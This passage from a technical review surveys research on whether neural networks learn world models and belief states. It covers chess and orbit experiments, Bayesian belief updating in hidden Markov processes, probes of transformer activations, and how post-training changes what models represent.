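Not all of these failures show ignorance of how the pieces move. In the paper's breakdown for the next-token network in the first row, 44.5% of games against the strongest adversary failed because of illegal moves and 50.2% because of a wrongly declared ending. Against random moves, the figures are 9.3% and 16.4%, which leaves much of the 67.3% failure rate unexplained. The strongest adversary's advantage over random play is therefore larger for illegal moves alone than for failures overall.

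Game length also affects the results. The training data contained no games longer than 150 moves, and many networks suddenly became unreliable after move 150, especially those trained on all legal options. This makes them look worse in the table than they were for most of the game. Against random moves, their games lasted about 131 moves on average, compared with about 107 for the next-token network. An illegal move at move 151 still shows that a network is unsound, but it may reflect the untrained length more than a failure to learn the rules of chess. But the strongest adversary's games against the all-options network lasted only 81 moves on average, so many of its wins must have come before move 150. This network was unsound even though Gold's obstacle, the lack of information about what is illegal, hardly applies to it.

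The next-token network trained on Lichess games looked far better. Random moves beat it in only 10.7% of games, and the strongest adversary did so in fewer than 40%. When Balogh and Jelasity replaced the familiar openings with 30 random legal moves per player, random play won 49.5% of games and the strongest adversary won 86.4%. They suggest that a network trained on good play gives most of its probability to a few strong moves, which steers games back towards familiar positions. Even with the familiar openings, a modified adversary that maximised the total probability of illegal replies won 48.1%.

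A single illegal move proves that a network is unsound, and anyone with a chessboard can check it. Searching for an illegal move and not finding one is much weaker evidence that the network is sound. The Lichess network was just as unsound before the researchers changed the openings, but a test that stopped before that change would have made it look much safer. There are far too many legal games to try them all, so establishing soundness would take a proof that covers every input.

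Some rule violations also faithfully imitate the training data. About 70% of the Lichess games ended early, usually because someone resigned, and the network appears to have learned this human habit, which the formal rules leave out. When white played the network's own preferred moves, the network failed in 28.7% of games. It wrongly declared the game over in 21.2% of games and made illegal moves in only 3.0%.

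### A board that the network can ignore

If a network used the board that a probe reads to choose its moves, confusing the probe should cause illegal moves. Balogh and Jelasity's probe-confusing adversary made the probe much less accurate, but it usually won fewer games than random play. When it did force an illegal move from the next-token network trained on ten million random games, the probe's board was accurate enough to rule out that move 86% of the time.

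Training the network jointly with a probe that reads the board did not help either. After training on ten million random games, the probe was right on almost 100% of squares, yet the strongest adversary won 97.6% of games. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of their models, the board the probe reads has no causal role in the prediction.

Karvonen's chess experiment seems to contradict this, because subtracting a piece from the internal board changed which moves his network made. But Balogh and Jelasity, unlike Karvonen, probed only the last layer, and they did not test whether editing the board changed the moves. A network might use its board in the middle layers and still carry a readable copy in the last, as the image models that count objects appear to do. Balogh and Jelasity also found that the adjustments that would improve the probe's board are almost at right angles to those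 that would improve the next-token prediction. This is weak evidence, since two random directions in a 768-dimensional space are nearly at right angles anyway. However, their results show that an accurate board in the last layer does not guarantee that the next move will be legal.

### Accurate orbits and a nonsensical law

The tests so far examine a network on the task it was trained for. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examines what a network does when it learns something new. Johannes Kepler predicted the positions of planets by fitting ellipses to their orbits. Isaac Newton's laws predicted the same orbits and also applied to problems that had nothing to do with planets. If a network has learned Newton's world model, it should need only a few examples of a related task to predict the remaining cases correctly.

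What a learner assumes when the data leave the answer open is its *inductive bias*. The *inductive bias probe* measures it by retraining the network many times, and should not be confused with the probes that read activations. For a world with finitely many states, it works as follows:

1. Choose a world model to test for. It assigns a state $\phi(x)$ to every input $x$, as the rules of Othello assign a board to every list of moves.
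2. Give each state a random label, 0 or 1, and build a small dataset of 100 labelled inputs. Inputs with the same state always get the same label.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the network on this dataset.
4. Record the copy's predictions $\hat{m}_D(x)$ on inputs outside the dataset $D$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 100 datasets.
6. Across all the copies, compare the predictions for pairs of inputs.

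The comparison produces two scores, for respecting states and for distinguishing them:

$$\text{R-IB} = \Pr\big[\hat{m}_D(x_i) = \hat{m}_D(x_j) \mid \phi(x_i) = \phi(x_j)\big]$$

$$\text{D-IB} = \Pr\big[\hat{m}_D(x_i) \neq \hat{m}_D(x_j) \mid \phi(x_i) \neq \phi(x_j)\big]$$

The researchers rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Both are needed because a network that gave every input the same label would score perfectly on respecting states without distinguishing any of them. Where states vary continuously, as with planets, the method compares the network with an oracle, a simple model that receives the true state. The network should make similar predictions for inputs that the oracle treats alike.

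Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted planets' positions with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. But it did poorly on the inductive bias probe. The fine-tuned copies often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in similar states.

They then fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the gravitational force and used symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula, to describe its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance between them. For one sample of solar systems, the search returned a force proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which does not depend on distance. Each of the five samples produced a different formula. The same search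 found Newton's law in all five samples when the predictions came from a very simple method with access to the true state, so the examples were sufficient to recover the law.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the failure partly to how the network received its data. Each coordinate was given as one of 7,000 separate tokens, which were unrelated symbols at the start of training. A linear readout of the learned tokens recovered the coordinates with an $R^2$ of only about 0.86, too inaccurate to calculate distances reliably. Liu and colleagues also trained networks on plain numbers and varied how many past positions they could use. With two positions, a linear probe could recover the force from the activations with an $R^2$ of about 0.999. With 100 positions, the $R^2$ for force fell to about 0.9, but a probe could recover the dimensions of the ellipse with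 an $R^2$ of about 0.998. The network with the longer history also predicted orbits more accurately.

A network can therefore fail a test for Newton's world model because it has learned something closer to Kepler's. Liu and colleagues did not show that this happened in the original network, since their setup was simpler. They also did not edit the activations to check that their networks use the quantities the probes found. Fine-tuning may also cause a failure, since it changes the network being tested. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) raises this concern in its subtitle, "Invasive Adaptation Corrupts Latent Physics".

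A low score for distinguishing states can also be interpreted in more than one way. Vafa and colleagues found that Othello networks tend to treat different boards alike when the boards allow the same next moves. Beckmann and colleagues found similar grouping in the Manhattan network, even though it had an accurate map. The grouping was useful in that network because one that treats two intersections with the same legal turns alike will still make a legal turn.

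Every test in this section checks a network against a world model that somebody has supplied. Chess has one set of rules, and a street map can be checked against the actual streets. Planetary orbits already have two good descriptions, and a network can match one while failing a test for the other. Most topics that people ask language models about have no complete description to test against.

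## How a next-token predictor comes to hold probabilities

Unlike a list of chess moves, most text leaves part of the world hidden, so a network can at best have a belief state, which assigns a probability to each possible hidden state. To check whether it has one, researchers need to be able to calculate the correct probabilities. They therefore generate the training text themselves, usually with a *hidden Markov model*, a process that moves at random between unseen states and emits a visible token at each move.

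### Updating a belief by hand

A hidden Markov model has one matrix (a table of numbers) for each token. The entry $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ is the probability that the process, when in state $i$, emits token $x$ and moves to state $j$. An observer who knows the matrices but sees only the tokens can keep a belief state $\eta$, a row of probabilities with one entry for each hidden state. When token $x$ arrives, Bayes' rule gives the new belief state:

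$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)}\, \mathbf{1}}$$

For each state the process might have been in, the numerator multiplies the observer's probability for that state by the chance of emitting $x$ from it, and assigns the result to the next state. The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so the denominator is the sum of the numerator's entries. Dividing by this sum makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The sum is also the probability the observer gave to $x$ before it arrived, so anyone who has the belief state can calculate the next-token probabilities from it.

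Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, illustrate the update with the Zero-One-Random process. It emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. Its three hidden states are S0, S1 and SR, named after the token that comes next. With the states in that order, the matrices are

$$T^{(0)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ \tfrac12 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad T^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \\ \tfrac12 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

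Suppose an observer starts with no idea where in the cycle the process is, and then sees a 1. Either the process was in S1, which always emits a 1 and leads to SR, or it was in SR, which emits a 1 half the time and leads to S0. The first explanation is twice as likely as the second:

$$\left(\tfrac13, \tfrac13, \tfrac13\right) T^{(1)} = \left(\tfrac16, 0, \tfrac13\right), \quad \text{which rescales to} \quad \left(\tfrac13, 0, \tfrac23\right)$$

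If a 0 comes next, the process may have been in S0, which always emits a 0, or in SR, which does so half the time. SR was twice as likely to begin with, so the two explanations now balance:

$$\left(\tfrac13, 0, \tfrac23\right) T^{(0)} = \left(\tfrac13, \tfrac13, 0\right), \quad \text{which rescales to} \quad \left(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, 0\right)$$

If the observer had seen a second 1 instead of the 0, it would have known the state from then on. S0 never emits a 1, so the process must have been in SR before the second 1 and in S0 after it.

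As Ray, Riechers and Shai (2026), in *The Geometry of Nonergodic Composition*, point out, every possible text leads to one of only seven belief states:

| Tokens seen | Belief over (S0, S1, SR) | Chance that the next token is 1 | If the next token is 0, chance that a 1 follows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 0 | (1/3, 2/3, 0) | 2/3 | 1 |
| 1 | (1/3, 0, 2/3) | 1/3 | 1/2 |
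| 10 | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 1/2 | 1 |
| 11 | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| 00 | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | a 0 cannot come next |
| 01 | (0, 0, 1) | 1/2 | 0 |

So predicting this process is more complicated than generating it. The generator has three states, while the observer needs seven.

### Why the next-token odds are not enough

The next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1 at the start, after "10", and after "01", but these three belief states give different odds for later tokens. If the next token is 0, the one after it is certain to be 1 in the "10" case and cannot be 1 in the "01" case. A predictor that had kept only its next-token odds could not tell these two cases apart when the 0 arrived, so its following prediction would be wrong in at least one of them. To predict well at every step, a predictor that reads one token at a time must therefore distinguish any two histories that give different odds for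 later tokens, even if they give the same odds for the next one.

This requirement defines a belief state without reference to hidden states. *The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) defines a belief state for a text as a vector that one can use to generate continuations with the correct probabilities. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) uses the statistical term *sufficient statistic*, meaning a summary that is as useful for predicting the future as the whole history.

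The argument is weaker for transformers, which don't have to compress the past into one summary because they can look back at every earlier position. Hu and colleagues prove that a transformer can predict every next token perfectly even if the vector it uses to produce its output is not a belief state. In the Zero-One-Random process, that vector could contain only "one half" after both "10" and "01", as long as the network worked out the difference between them again once the next token arrived. Shai and colleagues therefore hypothesize, but do not prove, that the information a transformer needs to predict the whole future is present somewhere across its layers at each position.

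It's also not obvious which hidden states a network would have beliefs about. The network receives only tokens, and infinitely many hidden Markov models can produce the same tokens with the same probabilities. Shai and colleagues expect the network to have beliefs about the states of the smallest such model.

### A fractal in the residual stream

The test of this hypothesis used a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states, each with its own letter (A, B or C). At each step, the process stays in its current state with probability 90% and moves to each of the others with probability 5%. It then emits the letter of the state it is now in with probability 85%, and each of the other letters with probability 7.5%.

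An observer who starts with no information and sees an A should be 85% sure that the process is in the A state. A second A raises this to 97%. If the second letter is a B instead, the probabilities become about 36% for the A state, 59% for the B state and 5% for the C state. The observer never becomes certain, because any letter may be misleading and the state may have just changed. There are therefore infinitely many possible belief states.

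A point in a triangle can represent three probabilities that add up to 1, with each corner standing for certainty about one state. Each letter moves every point in the triangle towards one corner, which squeezes the triangle into a smaller, distorted copy of itself. The next letter does the same to that copy. After many letters, the points an observer can reach form a fractal, a pattern made of smaller copies of itself.

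The researchers trained a transformer with four layers and a 64-number residual stream to predict the next letter. It never received the hidden states, the matrices or the correct beliefs. They then ran it on every possible input of up to ten letters, recording its activations after the last layer and calculating the correct belief state for each input. They trained a linear probe on this data, using linear regression to find the best linear map from the 64 activations to the three probabilities.

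The plotted probe outputs reproduced the fractal, including its fine structure. The mean squared error was about 0.0004, so the probabilities were typically off by two percentage points or less. The pattern was absent at the start of training and sharpened as the network's predictions improved.

A regression with 64 inputs might produce the fractal by accident, so Shai and colleagues ran two further checks. First, they fitted the map on a random 20% of the inputs and tested it on the other 80%, and the error was about the same. Then they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, which kept the fractal as the target but broke its connection with the letters. The regression now placed every input at the centre of the triangle, which is the best guess when the activations contain no relevant information.

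### Is the fractal surprising?

When the result first appeared, some readers objected that the fractal comes from Bayes' rule and this particular process. Any system that tracks the correct probabilities will pass through exactly these points, so we should expect a good predictor to show them.

This is right about the shape, since the fractal only displays that three numbers have the right values for every input. But a linear probe might not have been able to read those values. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-set weights that solves a similar prediction task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. The experiment showed that ordinary training, on nothing but tokens, led a network to hold the correct probabilities for things it never observed, in a form simple enough for linear regression to find. The theory also specified all of the values in advance, so the prediction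 could easily have failed.

A more serious weakness of Mess3 as a test is that its next-token odds and belief states determine each other exactly, through a linear formula. A network that represented only the next-token odds would produce the same fractal, so the experiment cannot show that the network keeps any information about the more distant future.

For this reason, the same researchers also trained a transformer on a process that emits two random bits followed by a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. This process has 36 belief states, many of which share the same next-token odds. The probe recovered their arrangement. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between the true belief states ($R^2 = 0.95$), but matched distances between next-token odds much less well ($R^2 = 0.31$). The network therefore represented histories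 differently even when they gave the same next-token odds.

However, the probe worked only when it received the activations of all layers together. The last layer had lost many of the distinctions, as Hu and colleagues' theorem allows. Combining the layers also gives a probe more information from which it could compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the model.

Ray, Riechers and Shai's more recent experiment avoids this problem. They combined two versions of Mess3 that had different settings but used the same three letters. One version, chosen at random, generated the whole of each text, so an observer has to work out which version is active as well as what state it is in. With six hidden states in total, a belief has five independent numbers, while the probabilities for the next letter have only two. A linear map from a single layer recovered the full beliefs with an $R^2$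 of about 0.985, compared with about 0.45 for an untrained network. This is good evidence that the trained network holds information about the future beyond the next token. Ray and colleagues add that the pattern emerges most cleanly when the weights start out small, so it depends partly on how training is set up.

Probe scores need to be compared with scores from untrained networks. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained small transformers on four-state hidden Markov models, and linear probes recovered the correct beliefs with an $R^2$ between 0.78 and 0.93. But probes on untrained networks did about as well, and so did a probe that received only the last four tokens. In these processes, a few recent tokens contain most of the information about the hidden state, and even a network with random weights preserves it. Training stopped as soon as the networks came close to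 the best possible loss, so longer training might have made more of a difference. Still, a high probe score on a process of this kind is weak evidence of what a network has learned.

Evidence that a network represents beliefs does not show that it uses them. Shai and colleagues state that they showed only representation, and did not test whether the network updates its beliefs by anything like Bayes' rule. X intervened on a network by replacing its activations with the average activations for a particular hidden state. When the tokens gave clear evidence about the state, this moved the network's predictions towards those correct for the chosen state, while the average for a wrong state moved them away. The effect was weaker when the evidence was less clear, and with very unclear evidence it no longer depended on choosing the right state. Larger models can represent a belief without using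 it, since *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reports a pretrained language model in which a probe reads the belief accurately but interventions on it fail.

### How attention approximates the update

Each step of the belief update starts from the result of the previous one, whereas attention combines information from all earlier positions at once. Simplex, the research organisation behind most of these experiments, describes this as a deep tension, since a transformer's first attention layer has no running belief to update. The vector this layer copies from an earlier position can depend on the token there, but not on the tokens before it.

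Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what belief updating becomes under this restriction. The observer starts from the belief that would be right without any evidence, then adds a separate correction for each token:

$$\Pr(S_d) + \sum_{s=1}^{d} \big[ \Pr(S_d \mid z_s) - \Pr(S_d) \big]$$

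Here $S_d$ is the hidden state at the current position $d$, and $z_s$ is the token at position $s$. Each term in the sum is how much the observer's probabilities would change if the observer had seen only that token. Older tokens count for less, because the process may have changed state since. In Mess3, if the chance of moving to each of the other states is $x$, a term is multiplied by $1-3x$ with every step.

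Take a version of Mess3 in which $x$ is 0.15 and the process emits the current state's own letter 60% of the time. A single A raises the probability of the A state from 33% to 60%, a correction of 27 percentage points. One step later, that correction has shrunk to 15 points. After an A and then a B, the two methods give these probabilities:

| Method | A state | B state | C state |
|---|---|---|---|
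| Adding separate corrections | 35% | 53% | 13% |
| Exact belief update | 32% | 51% | 17% |

The approximation is good here, but it can fail badly when each token is more informative. With the 2024 experiment's settings, two As in a row would give the A state a "probability" of 129%, so a step after attention has to correct the result.

Piotrowski and colleagues trained single-layer transformers on many versions of Mess3 and examined the residual stream after the attention step and again after the MLP. After attention, the activations formed a fractal that differed from the one for the correct beliefs. It closely matched the sum of separate corrections when the process emitted the current state's own letter between 20% and 60% of the time, and less closely outside that range. The attention weights depended mostly on distance and fell by about the predicted factor of $1-3x$ per step. The vectors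 that attention added for the three letters pointed towards the three corners of a triangle. The MLP then transformed the first fractal into the correct one.

The theory also predicts when a network will fail. If $x$ is 0.5, the process changes state at every step. An A then makes the A state likely now, less likely than usual one step later, and more likely than usual the step after that. The correction for the A has to alternate between positive and negative, but attention weights cannot be negative, so a single attention step should not be enough. A layer can contain several attention steps that run side by side, called *heads*. As predicted, networks with one head learned a distorted pattern and made worse predictions. With a second head, which pushed in the opposite direction, networks learned the correct pattern.

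This is better evidence of belief updating than a probe, because it matches the network's own weights to the steps of a calculation and correctly predicts what happens when a necessary part is missing. But it applies only to very small networks and one family of processes. Piotrowski and colleagues also have no formula for what the MLP does, and their theory predicts the wrong direction for the input vectors at the first two positions.

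### Several hidden variables at once

A belief over all combinations of several hidden variables quickly becomes too large for any network. Twenty variables with three possible values each have about 3.5 billion combinations, and a full belief state needs a probability for every one. If the variables are independent, a separate belief about each is enough. Each belief needs only two numbers, since the three probabilities add up to 1, so twenty beliefs need 40.

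Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested which of these forms a transformer learns. They ran five hidden processes in parallel, three of them versions of Mess3, and each process emitted a symbol at every step. They then replaced each combination of five symbols with a single token, which gave 432 tokens. Nothing in an individual token showed the network that it stood for five separate symbols.

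A joint belief over all five processes would vary in 242 dimensions, and five separate beliefs would vary in 10. Because a few dimensions can account for most of the variation, a better comparison is how many are needed to explain 95% of it, which would be 135 for a joint belief and 10 for separate ones. The network's activations needed around 100 at the start of training and 11 by the end. The four-layer network in the main experiment had a residual stream of only 120 numbers, too few for the joint belief. Networks with 480 gave similar results, so lack of space doesn't explain the preference for separate beliefs.

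The researchers also varied one process at a time, holding the other four fixed, and recorded which directions in the activations changed. The directions for the five processes took up 14 dimensions when counted separately and 12 when pooled, so they overlapped only a little. The network represented its five beliefs in nearly perpendicular parts of the residual stream. Much of this separation was already present in the vectors the network assigned to tokens before the first layer.

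This experiment shows how the network arranges its information. It does not add to the evidence that networks represent more than next-token prediction requires, because in each of the five processes the belief state and the odds for the next symbol determine each other, as they do in Mess3.

Separate beliefs can be exact even when the processes influence one another, provided the token leaves no remaining connection between their hidden states. In a second experiment, each process depended on the symbols emitted by the ones before it in a chain, and the network still learned separate representations. Bridge does not meet this condition. A declarer who kept a separate probability for each unseen card would ignore the fact that every hand contains exactly thirteen cards, which is why five hearts on the right make the queen of spades more likely to be on the left.

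The researchers replaced some of the tokens with random ones to see what happens when treating the five processes separately loses information. An observer can't tell which tokens are genuine, but a token that fits badly with what is known about one process is probably a replacement, so it carries little information about the other four. The correct beliefs about the five processes are therefore linked. The networks still started by learning roughly ten dimensions, within a few hundred training steps. They stayed close to ten when few tokens were replaced, but when more were replaced they later expanded into further dimensions, and their predictions improved.

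Shai and colleagues interpret this as a built-in tendency to divide the world into parts, even when doing so somewhat reduces accuracy. Another possibility is that the network learns the most useful structure first, and the five separate beliefs provide most of what helps prediction here. Under either explanation, a network that has not finished learning may estimate each hidden variable well but miss the connections between them.

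## Belief states in large language models

Shai and colleagues found belief states in small networks trained only on tokens from a process with known rules. Nobody can calculate the correct beliefs for ordinary text, so researchers have planted known hidden variables in increasingly realistic text and searched models trained on natural text for patterns like those in the small networks. They also need to find out whether a model uses the beliefs it represents.

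Some very small networks form belief states. Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, trained 45 transformers with 4,051 parameters each. Each group of three tokens in the text contained, in random order, one token for a cause, which is plus or minus, and two for its effects. Suppose each effect matches the cause 80% of the time. After one plus effect, the odds that the cause is plus are 4 to 1. A second plus effect raises them to 16 to 1, while a minus effect brings them back to even. The text used three sets of tokens with different match rates. For one set, training never required the network to infer the cause from both effects, but it learned to do so approximately. When the researchers edited the network's internal belief, its predictions changed as Bayes' rule requires.

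### A variable planted in ordinary text

In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) steered Google's language model Gemma-2-2B as it wrote ordinary text, adding vectors to its activations to change its output. The vectors came from a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that represents each activation as a combination of a few directions from a long list. Many of these directions correspond to recognisable features of text. Jerpelea chose eight unrelated directions, arranged them in a ring and applied one at a time. At each token, the active direction stayed the same with probability 95% and otherwise switched to one of its two neighbours, so each direction lasted about 20 tokens on average.

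A new transformer with 110 million parameters, the student, then learned from about 100 million tokens of this text. It never received the directions or the ring. To find out how well anyone could track the active direction, Jerpelea calculated the beliefs of an optimal observer. This observer knows the ring, and also knows how likely the teacher would be to write each token under each of the eight directions. It applies the belief update from the toy experiments, with the teacher's probabilities in place of a fixed table:

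$$b_t(j) \propto \sum_i b_{t-1}(i)\, T_{ij}\, P_j(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $b_{t-1}(i)$ is the probability that direction $i$ was active at the previous token, and $T_{ij}$ is the probability of moving from $i$ to $j$. $P_j$ is the probability that the teacher, steered along $j$, assigns to the new token $x_t$ given the preceding text. Most tokens are almost equally likely under different directions, so even this observer identifies the active direction only 76.2% of the time.

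A linear probe on the student's best layer picked the right direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. It predicted the observer's full set of probabilities with an $R^2$ of 0.49, about half of what probes achieved in the best toy experiments.

A second student was trained on text in which the active direction jumped to any of the other seven with equal probability. A probe on this student, tested on the ring text, still reached an $R^2$ of 0.41 and an accuracy of 52%. Most of the first student's score therefore requires only recognising the active direction from the text, without knowing which directions can follow it. Jerpelea attributes the remaining 0.08 in $R^2$ to knowledge of the ring, because the two students scored the same at the start of each document. The direction had not yet changed there, so knowing the ring could not help.

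Better evidence that the student learned the ring comes from how it represents the eight directions. Jerpelea averaged its activations for each direction, again using only the start of each document, and looked for a plane in which the averages formed a circle. Of the 2,520 possible circular orders, the true one fitted best. In the second student, and in a third that learned from unsteered text, the true order fitted no better than a typical one. However, Jerpelea did not edit the student's activations, so the experiment shows only that the student represents these beliefs.

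### Beliefs formed from a prompt

Models trained on natural text can also form beliefs about a random process from samples in a prompt. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave Meta's Llama-3.2-1B lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution, for example with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the distribution. Its activations lay along one smooth curve when the mean varied across prompts, and along another when the standard deviation varied.

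The researchers then tried to move the model's mean from 300 to 500 without changing the spread. They first moved the activations in a straight line towards those for a mean of 700 and stopped when the mean reached 500. This made the spread much too wide. Moving them along the curve instead kept the spread close to 100. Common steering methods use straight lines, so they may change beliefs that the experimenter meant to leave alone.

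These edits changed the last layer, which determines the output almost directly, so they are only weak evidence that the model computes with its beliefs. The mean and spread are also properties of the distribution for the next number, so a network that represented only its next-token odds could produce the same result, as with Mess3, the simple process behind the fractal. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* treats prompting and steering as two ways to change a model's belief in a concept, with steering acting on the prior probability. This may explain why steering works, but successful steering alone does not prove that the model had a belief to change.

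Another difficulty is deciding which beliefs are correct. In one test, the mean switched from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers. An ideal observer who assumed that the distribution never changes would average all the numbers, and after 100 new ones would still estimate the mean at about 336. Llama's mean moved to 700 much faster, while its spread widened and took about 300 tokens to settle. When the mean kept switching back and forth, Llama adapted faster each time. But an ideal observer who allowed for sudden changes would also adapt quickly. Unless we know what a model assumes about the world, we can't tell from a mismatch with one ideal observer whether it has updated its beliefs badly.

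*Large language models develop belief state geometry in-context* (Balcells and colleagues, 2026) used processes for which the correct beliefs are known. *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes and repeats the experiment. A language model reads 20,000 tokens from a hidden Markov model it has never seen, and researchers use linear probes to try to recover the belief state from the language model's activations. According to Li and colleagues, the original study found that open language models reconstruct the correct beliefs and use them. The models also keep parts of the belief that do not affect the next token, which the experiment with lists of numbers could not establish.

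Li and colleagues tested three pairs of Alibaba's Qwen models, each a pretrained model and its post-trained version. Probes recovered the beliefs from both versions, and the peak $R^2$ for the full belief state differed by at most 0.05 between them. Steering along the probes' directions also changed both versions' predictions. This is the most direct evidence so far that language models trained on natural text can form belief states and use them. But a stream of 20,000 random symbols is very unlike an ordinary document, so these results do not show which hidden variables, if any, a model tracks in this way when it processes a news article.

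### A search in natural text

In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) looked for belief states in Gemma-2-9B as it read ordinary web text, without deciding in advance what the beliefs would be about. Beliefs about three hidden states can be plotted in a triangle, as for Mess3, so Levinson searched for groups of sparse autoencoder features whose combined activity filled a triangle or, for four states, a tetrahedron. On a toy network that had learned five hidden processes at once, the method recovered all five, with an average $R^2$ of 0.61. In Gemma, it found 13 candidates, and the corners of their shapes seemed to represent things like levels of formality or types of word.

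A group of features can fill a triangle without representing probabilities, for instance if each feature marks a different kind of text. Levinson therefore tested whether position in the triangle predicted Gemma's next-token probabilities better than the best single feature did. Five of the 13 candidate groups passed, either near the corners or in the interior. All three comparison groups of randomly chosen features failed.

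In the second test, which was causal, Levinson pushed the activations towards a corner, and another language model judged whether the continuation fitted that corner's description. One of the five candidates that had passed the first test also had the highest steering score, 0.419. Its corners appear to represent the first, second and third person.

This evidence is limited. The other four candidates that passed the first test could not be given the second, because the judge could not reliably recognise enough of their corners even in unsteered text. One of the random groups had a steering score of 0.358, higher than all but one of the real candidates. The winning candidate also passed the predictive test only near the corners. In the interior, where a belief would be uncertain, its position had no predictive value (an average $R^2$ of −0.003), while the best single feature reached 0.093.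 This would be expected if the features marked categories such as "first person" but not their probabilities. Levinson does not consider belief tracking confirmed, and notes that confirming it would require natural text with reliable labels for the hidden states.

### What post-training does to a belief

Most people use models that have been through post-training, which rewards good answers. Much of what a model learned to track for prediction may not affect that reward. Li and colleagues studied what happens to this information in small networks, where they could calculate exactly which parts of a belief made no difference to the reward.

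The main process can be pictured as emitting the letters A, a, B, b, C and c. One hidden variable governs the letter and another governs whether it is a capital. In pretraining, the network must predict both. In post-training, it picks one of the six tokens and is rewarded if the letter matches the hidden letter state, whatever its case, so its belief about case no longer affects how much reward it can earn.

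The case variable has three hidden states: one produces capitals 95% of the time, one produces small letters 95% of the time, and one produces both equally often. An observer split evenly between the first two states and an observer certain of the third both expect a capital next with probability 50%. If a capital appears, the first observer should expect another with a probability of about 81%, and the second with a probability of still 50%. The belief about case therefore has a part that affects the prediction of the next token, which Li and colleagues call visible, and a part that affects only later predictions, which they call invisible.

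They measured three things before and after post-training:

- **Represented:** how accurately a linear probe can recover the belief about case from the activations.
- **Used:** how much the network's choice changes when the history is replaced with one that has the same letters but different capitals.
- **Share of variance:** how much of the total variation in the activations the belief about case accounts for.

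If the probe can no longer recover the information, training has *erased* it. If the probe still works but the choice no longer depends on the information, training has *rerouted* the decision around it. If only the share of variance falls, training has *rescaled* the information. The table gives each measurement as a fraction of its value in the pretrained network:

| Post-training method | Represented (visible part) | Represented (invisible part) | Used | Share of variance |
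|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, strong anchor | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Reinforcement learning, no anchor | 0.97 | 0.77–0.81 | 0.53–0.67 | 0.07–0.10 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, long weight decay | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.06 | 0.002 |

After supervised fine-tuning, in which the network learns to copy example answers, the probe recovered the visible part of the belief 98% as well as before, but the belief about case had only 15% of its original effect on the network's choice. A network trained by reinforcement learning with a strong anchor earned almost exactly the same reward without any reduction in this effect, so the task did not require the network to ignore case.

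The anchor is a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid h)$ is the probability that the pretrained model gives to answer $a$ after history $h$, and $q(h)_a$ is the expected reward, the best anchored model is

$$\pi^*(a \mid h) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid h)\, \exp\!\big(q(h)_a / \beta\big)$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. A and a earn the same reward, so the exponential multiplies both by the same amount. If the pretrained model preferred A to a by 3 to 1 after some history, the anchored model has the same preference. That preference came from the belief about case, so the belief continues to affect the choice. In supervised fine-tuning, whoever writes the examples chooses the case. If they pay no attention to the history when choosing it, the network learns to ignore it too.

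Li and colleagues report that most current reinforcement learning methods leave out the anchor. Without it, the small networks settled on one case for each letter, almost regardless of the history. In a similar experiment, two Qwen models did the opposite and exaggerated their original preferences by a factor of ten to twenty. The researchers do not know why the two kinds of model differ, but neither lost the information.

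Erasure took much more pressure, with 50,000 training steps and strong *weight decay*, which continually shrinks the weights. The invisible part, which neither the reward nor the next token depends on, was the only part almost completely removed.

The share of variance is a poor guide to the other two measurements. In 153 of the 172 runs where it fell below a tenth of its original value, the network still represented at least 90% of the information. A network can store a belief at a smaller scale and amplify it later. The researchers confirmed this by shrinking the belief about case to a tenth of its size in a trained network and adjusting the next step to compensate. The belief's share of variance fell by a factor of between 20 and 100, but neither the probe's accuracy nor the network's behaviour changed.

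### Consequences for auditors

An auditor needs both a probe and an intervention to establish whether a fine-tuned model still encodes something it learned earlier and whether it still uses that information. In the supervised case above, an auditor who examined only the model's choices might wrongly conclude that training had removed the belief about case, while one who used only a probe might wrongly conclude that the model still relied on it.

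The intervention's effect also has to be measured on the outputs that matter, because information that barely affects one kind of answer can still influence another. After supervised fine-tuning, changing the capitals in the history had 15% of its original effect on the network's choice and 56% on the network's ordinary next-token predictions.

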